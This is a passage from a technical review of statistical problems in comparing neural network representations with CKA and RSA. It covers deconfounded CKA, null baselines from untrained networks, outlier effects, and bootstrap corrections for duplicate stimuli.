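Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed this effect in the first layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier. They made two "random" networks by adding Gaussian noise with variance 1 to every parameter of a pretrained network. They compared this pair with a second pair, the pretrained network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The random pair had a CKA of 0.99 and the trained pair 0.95, although the trained pair should have more in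 common.

That illustration computed plug-in CKA on only 20 images, so self-pairs may account for part of both scores. If each layer had an effective dimension of 5, for example, the random-pairing baseline would be 0.26.

In a larger experiment, Cui and colleagues compared 50 random networks with one another on the CIFAR-10 test set. They made these networks either by adding much stronger noise to the pretrained weights or by permuting the weights within each layer. They then compared the network pretrained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of these 50 pairs that scored above the 95% interval of the random pairs. The last two columns use an adjusted score, explained below.

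| Block of the network | CKA, noisy weights | CKA, permuted weights | Adjusted, noisy weights | Adjusted, permuted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 to 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% to 4% |

By the fourth block, ordinary CKA could hardly separate trained pairs from random ones, and in the last four blocks neither score could separate them. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers of the trained networks differ because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes.

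### Regressing out the similarity of the inputs

Cui and colleagues adjust CKA in three steps:

1. Compute the Gram matrix K0 of the raw inputs, such as pixel values.
2. Subtract from each network's Gram matrix the multiple of K0 that leaves the smallest sum of squared entries.
3. Remove the negative eigenvalues that the subtraction creates, rescale the matrices and compute CKA from them.

The result is called deconfounded CKA, or dCKA. It is easy to confuse with debiased CKA, but it uses plug-in HSIC and does not correct for finite-sample bias.

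Apart from the change to the eigenvalues, the adjusted score is a partial correlation. Let c12 be the CKA between the two networks, and let c10 and c20 be the CKA of each network with the inputs. Subtracting the multiples of K0 gives

adjusted CKA = (c12 - c10·c20) / √( (1 - c10²)(1 - c20²) ).

If two networks each have a CKA of 0.9 with the images and 0.81 with each other, the adjusted score is zero, because their resemblance to the images accounts for all their similarity. If all three scores are 0.99, the adjusted score is 0.50. The formula also works with three debiased scores, which correct for self-pairs and make the change to the eigenvalues unnecessary.

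In the 20-image illustration, the adjustment lowered the random pair's score from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained pair's from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair scored higher, as expected. Cui and colleagues also trained a language model further on text in each of four languages and checked whether it changed less when the new language was harder to tell apart from English. The rank correlation between language similarity and model similarity rose from -0.36 with CKA to 0.92 after adjustment. The adjustment helped much less when they used similarity to predict differences in accuracy on corrupted images, raising the average correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

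A serious objection is that the adjustment can remove structure the networks share. If most photographs of fish are blue, pixel similarity between photographs partly predicts which ones show fish. Subtracting it then removes some of the agreement between two networks that have both learned to recognize fish. In the extreme case, two networks that both reproduce the pixel geometry exactly have nothing left to compare, although their geometries are identical.

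Input similarity is also harder to separate from the similarity of interest than the word "confounder" suggests. Two networks that never exchange information can resemble each other only through their inputs, training and designs. Removing everything the inputs contribute would remove nearly all similarity, and removing only the part that is linear in pixel similarity is a convenient choice. Cui and colleagues ran into this problem when they regressed out the previous layer instead of the pixels. This separated trained from random pairs better in deep blocks, but they warn that it discards the information from all earlier layers.

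The adjusted score can also describe a very small part of the data. If a network has a CKA of 0.99 with the images, subtracting pixel similarity leaves about 2% of the squared length of its Gram matrix. The adjusted score is best read as a measure only of how much two networks agree beyond pixel similarity, and reported alongside the ordinary score.

### Choosing the null hypothesis

CKA values from untrained networks can also serve as a null distribution. A permutation test shuffles the examples, whereas this comparison holds the images fixed and draws new random weights.

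| Comparison | Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all rows | The pairing carries no information | The systems share some structure on these inputs | Similarity between the images, or agreement about categories alone |
| Shuffle within categories | The pairing carries no information beyond the category | The systems agree about individual examples | Similarity between images of the same category |
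| Untrained networks, same images | Trained networks are no more similar than untrained ones | Training increased the similarity | Agreement about categories alone |

To claim that two trained networks represent individual images similarly beyond what their architecture provides, a researcher needs to compare their CKA both with that of untrained networks and with values obtained by shuffling images within categories. Even if the CKA exceeds that of untrained networks, training on the same labels may have taught the two networks the same categories and little else. Shuffling within categories tests for this, but two photographs of dogs can also have similar pixels, so a significant result could still come from pixel similarity that the architecture preserves without training.

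The number of independent untrained networks limits how small the p-value can be. Fifty networks form 1,225 pairs, but each network appears in 49 of them, so the CKA scores are not independent. Dividing the fifty networks into 25 pairs with no network in common gives a smallest possible p-value of 1/26, or about 0.038.

Beating untrained networks may also be easy. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compared 27 representations of speech with the acoustic arrangement of vowels, measured directly from recordings in 15 languages. It used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two systems through their matrices of distances between stimuli. Pretrained speech and audio models had a median score of 0.90, and the same kinds of network with random weights had 0.50. Spectral features that involve no learning scored 0.85. Most of the gain over untrained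 networks was therefore available without training, which a comparison with untrained networks alone would not show.

### A few outlying examples

A handful of examples can produce most of a CKA score. Suppose two systems each have 100 independent features of variance 1 and respond to 1,000 images. For 990 of the images, the two systems' responses are unrelated and lie about 10 units from the mean. In each system, the other ten images, perhaps nearly blank ones, lie 35 units from the mean in a single direction. Debiased CKA is about 0.54 with those ten images and about zero without them.

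Outliers can also hide similarity. If the two systems are identical except that those ten images are shifted 35 units in one of them, debiased CKA falls from 1 to about 0.61. The shift need not affect any prediction if later layers ignore that direction. Khaous and Wisniewski cite Davari and colleagues (2023) for the result that CKA can take arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computes.

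Debiasing does not remove the influence of the ten images, because it drops only the pairs that match an image with itself. The 90 ordered pairs of different images among the ten remain in the score. The permutation test does not reveal this influence either. Shuffling rarely lines up the same ten images in both systems, so the p-value is tiny, and the p-value is correct because the pairing does carry information.

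A researcher can check whether a few examples supply most of the numerator of debiased CKA by splitting it among the examples. The share of example i is the sum of A_ij·B_ij over all j, where A and B are the U-centered matrices. If a few examples do supply most of the total, the paper should also report the score without them. Whether to exclude them permanently depends on whether they are errors or a real part of the population.

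### Comparing two scores

Many studies ask whether one pair of systems is more similar than another, for example whether a network matches V1 better than it matches V4. Shuffling the rows cannot answer this, because it removes both similarities and so tests whether both are zero. The researcher needs to know how much the difference between the scores would vary if the experiment were repeated.

Two CKA scores being compared usually come from the same stimuli, so their errors are correlated. Suppose the debiased scores are 0.30 and 0.25, each has a standard error of 0.03, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is 0.03 × √(2 × 0.2) = 0.019, so the difference is 2.6 standard errors from zero. Treating the errors as independent would give a standard error of 0.042 and put the difference only 1.2 standard errors from zero. Comparing two separate error bars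 can therefore miss real differences.

The bootstrap estimates the standard error of the difference between two CKA scores by resampling the stimuli. Each resample draws n stimuli with replacement from the original n and recomputes both scores on that draw. The standard deviation of the differences across many resamples estimates the standard error. If the researcher picked the best-matching layer for each region, every resample must repeat that choice. The bootstrap does not remove bias, so the underestimate that comes from recording few neurons remains in the difference.

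Resampling the stimuli also matters in studies with many participants. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, simulated two models that matched the brain equally well on 1,000 stimuli, then ran experiments on smaller random subsets. When tests treated only the participants as a random sample, the false-positive rate rose with the number of participants, up to 60% with 40 participants. Every participant saw the same stimuli, so adding participants made it easier to detect differences that came only from which stimuli were chosen. Tests that also resampled the stimuli kept the false-positive rate below 5%.

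Resampling participants and stimuli together creates a smaller problem, because the simple bootstrap counts measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct this by running three bootstraps, one over participants, one over stimuli and one over both. Apart from small-sample factors, they get the corrected variance by adding the variances from the first two, doubling the sum and subtracting the variance from the third.

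### Duplicates in the bootstrap

The ordinary bootstrap fails for debiased CKA because a resample contains duplicates. If image 7 appears in rows 3 and 12, entry (3, 12) of the Gram matrix pairs the image with itself. Debiasing removes the diagonal but leaves this entry in.

Bootstrapping debiased CKA puts back the bias that the estimator removed, so the resampled scores center near plug-in CKA. Each resample is n draws with replacement from the n observed examples. The average of unbiased HSIC over resamples is therefore the HSIC of a population made up of only those examples, which is tr(KHLH)/n². This is the plug-in estimate with a slightly different divisor, which cancels in CKA.

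For two unrelated systems with 1,000 independent features each and 100 examples, debiased CKA is near zero and the bootstrap scores are near 0.91. An interval containing the middle 95% of the bootstrap scores would exclude both the observed score and the true value.

Schütt and colleagues faced the same problem in RSA. The distance between a stimulus and its duplicate is zero in the brain data and in every model, so every model predicts it perfectly, which raises every score. They exclude these distances from the comparison. In their simulations, the resulting standard errors were accurate with at least 40 stimuli and too large with fewer, which makes the tests conservative.

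This remedy carries over because linear CKA is a form of RSA, as Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed. The squared distance between examples i and j is

D_ij = K_ii + K_jj - 2K_ij.

Centering a matrix of squared distances removes K_ii and K_jj, because each depends on only one of the two examples, and leaves -2HKH. The factor -2 cancels in the cosine, so comparing the centered matrices gives exactly linear CKA. Including a zero distance between duplicates in RSA is therefore the same error as including a self-similarity off the diagonal in CKA. Williams concludes that researchers can adapt the methods of Schütt and colleagues to CKA.

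One adaptation keeps the U-centered matrices A and B of the full sample. If m_i is the number of times example i appears in the resample, the score is

Σ m_i m_j A_ij B_ij / √( Σ m_i m_j A_ij² · Σ m_i m_j B_ij² ), with all sums over i ≠ j.

The product m_i·m_j has the same average for every pair of different examples, so the resampled scores center near the observed debiased score. The calculation also does not require recomputing any Gram matrix.

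This bootstrap suits scores clearly above zero. For unrelated systems, its variance is about three times too large, because (m_i·m_j)² averages about 4 while the square of the average of m_i·m_j is about 1. A permutation test is better for deciding whether any similarity exists. Xiong and colleagues similarly suggest testing whether centered kernel distance is zero with a permutation test or a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights.

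Outliers widen the bootstrap interval, so a wide interval is a useful warning of them. In the example with ten outlying images, a resample with 7 draws from those images has a CKA of about 0.38, and one with 13 draws has a CKA of about 0.65.

Linear CKA depends little on which images are sampled when the sample is large. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) recomputed CKA between vision models 500 times on subsets of images. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images per subset, whereas CKA with a narrow RBF kernel still varied slightly more with 30,000.

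A bootstrap estimates only how much a result would vary with new stimuli of the same kind. Khaous and Wisniewski found that swapping the vowel categories in their comparison for the same number of others changed the gap between pretrained models and spectral features by 0.146 on average, although the gap itself was only 0.055. Increasing the number of categories from five to 28 changed it by 0.005. The standard error from one set of stimuli can therefore be small even when a different, equally defensible set would reverse the comparison.
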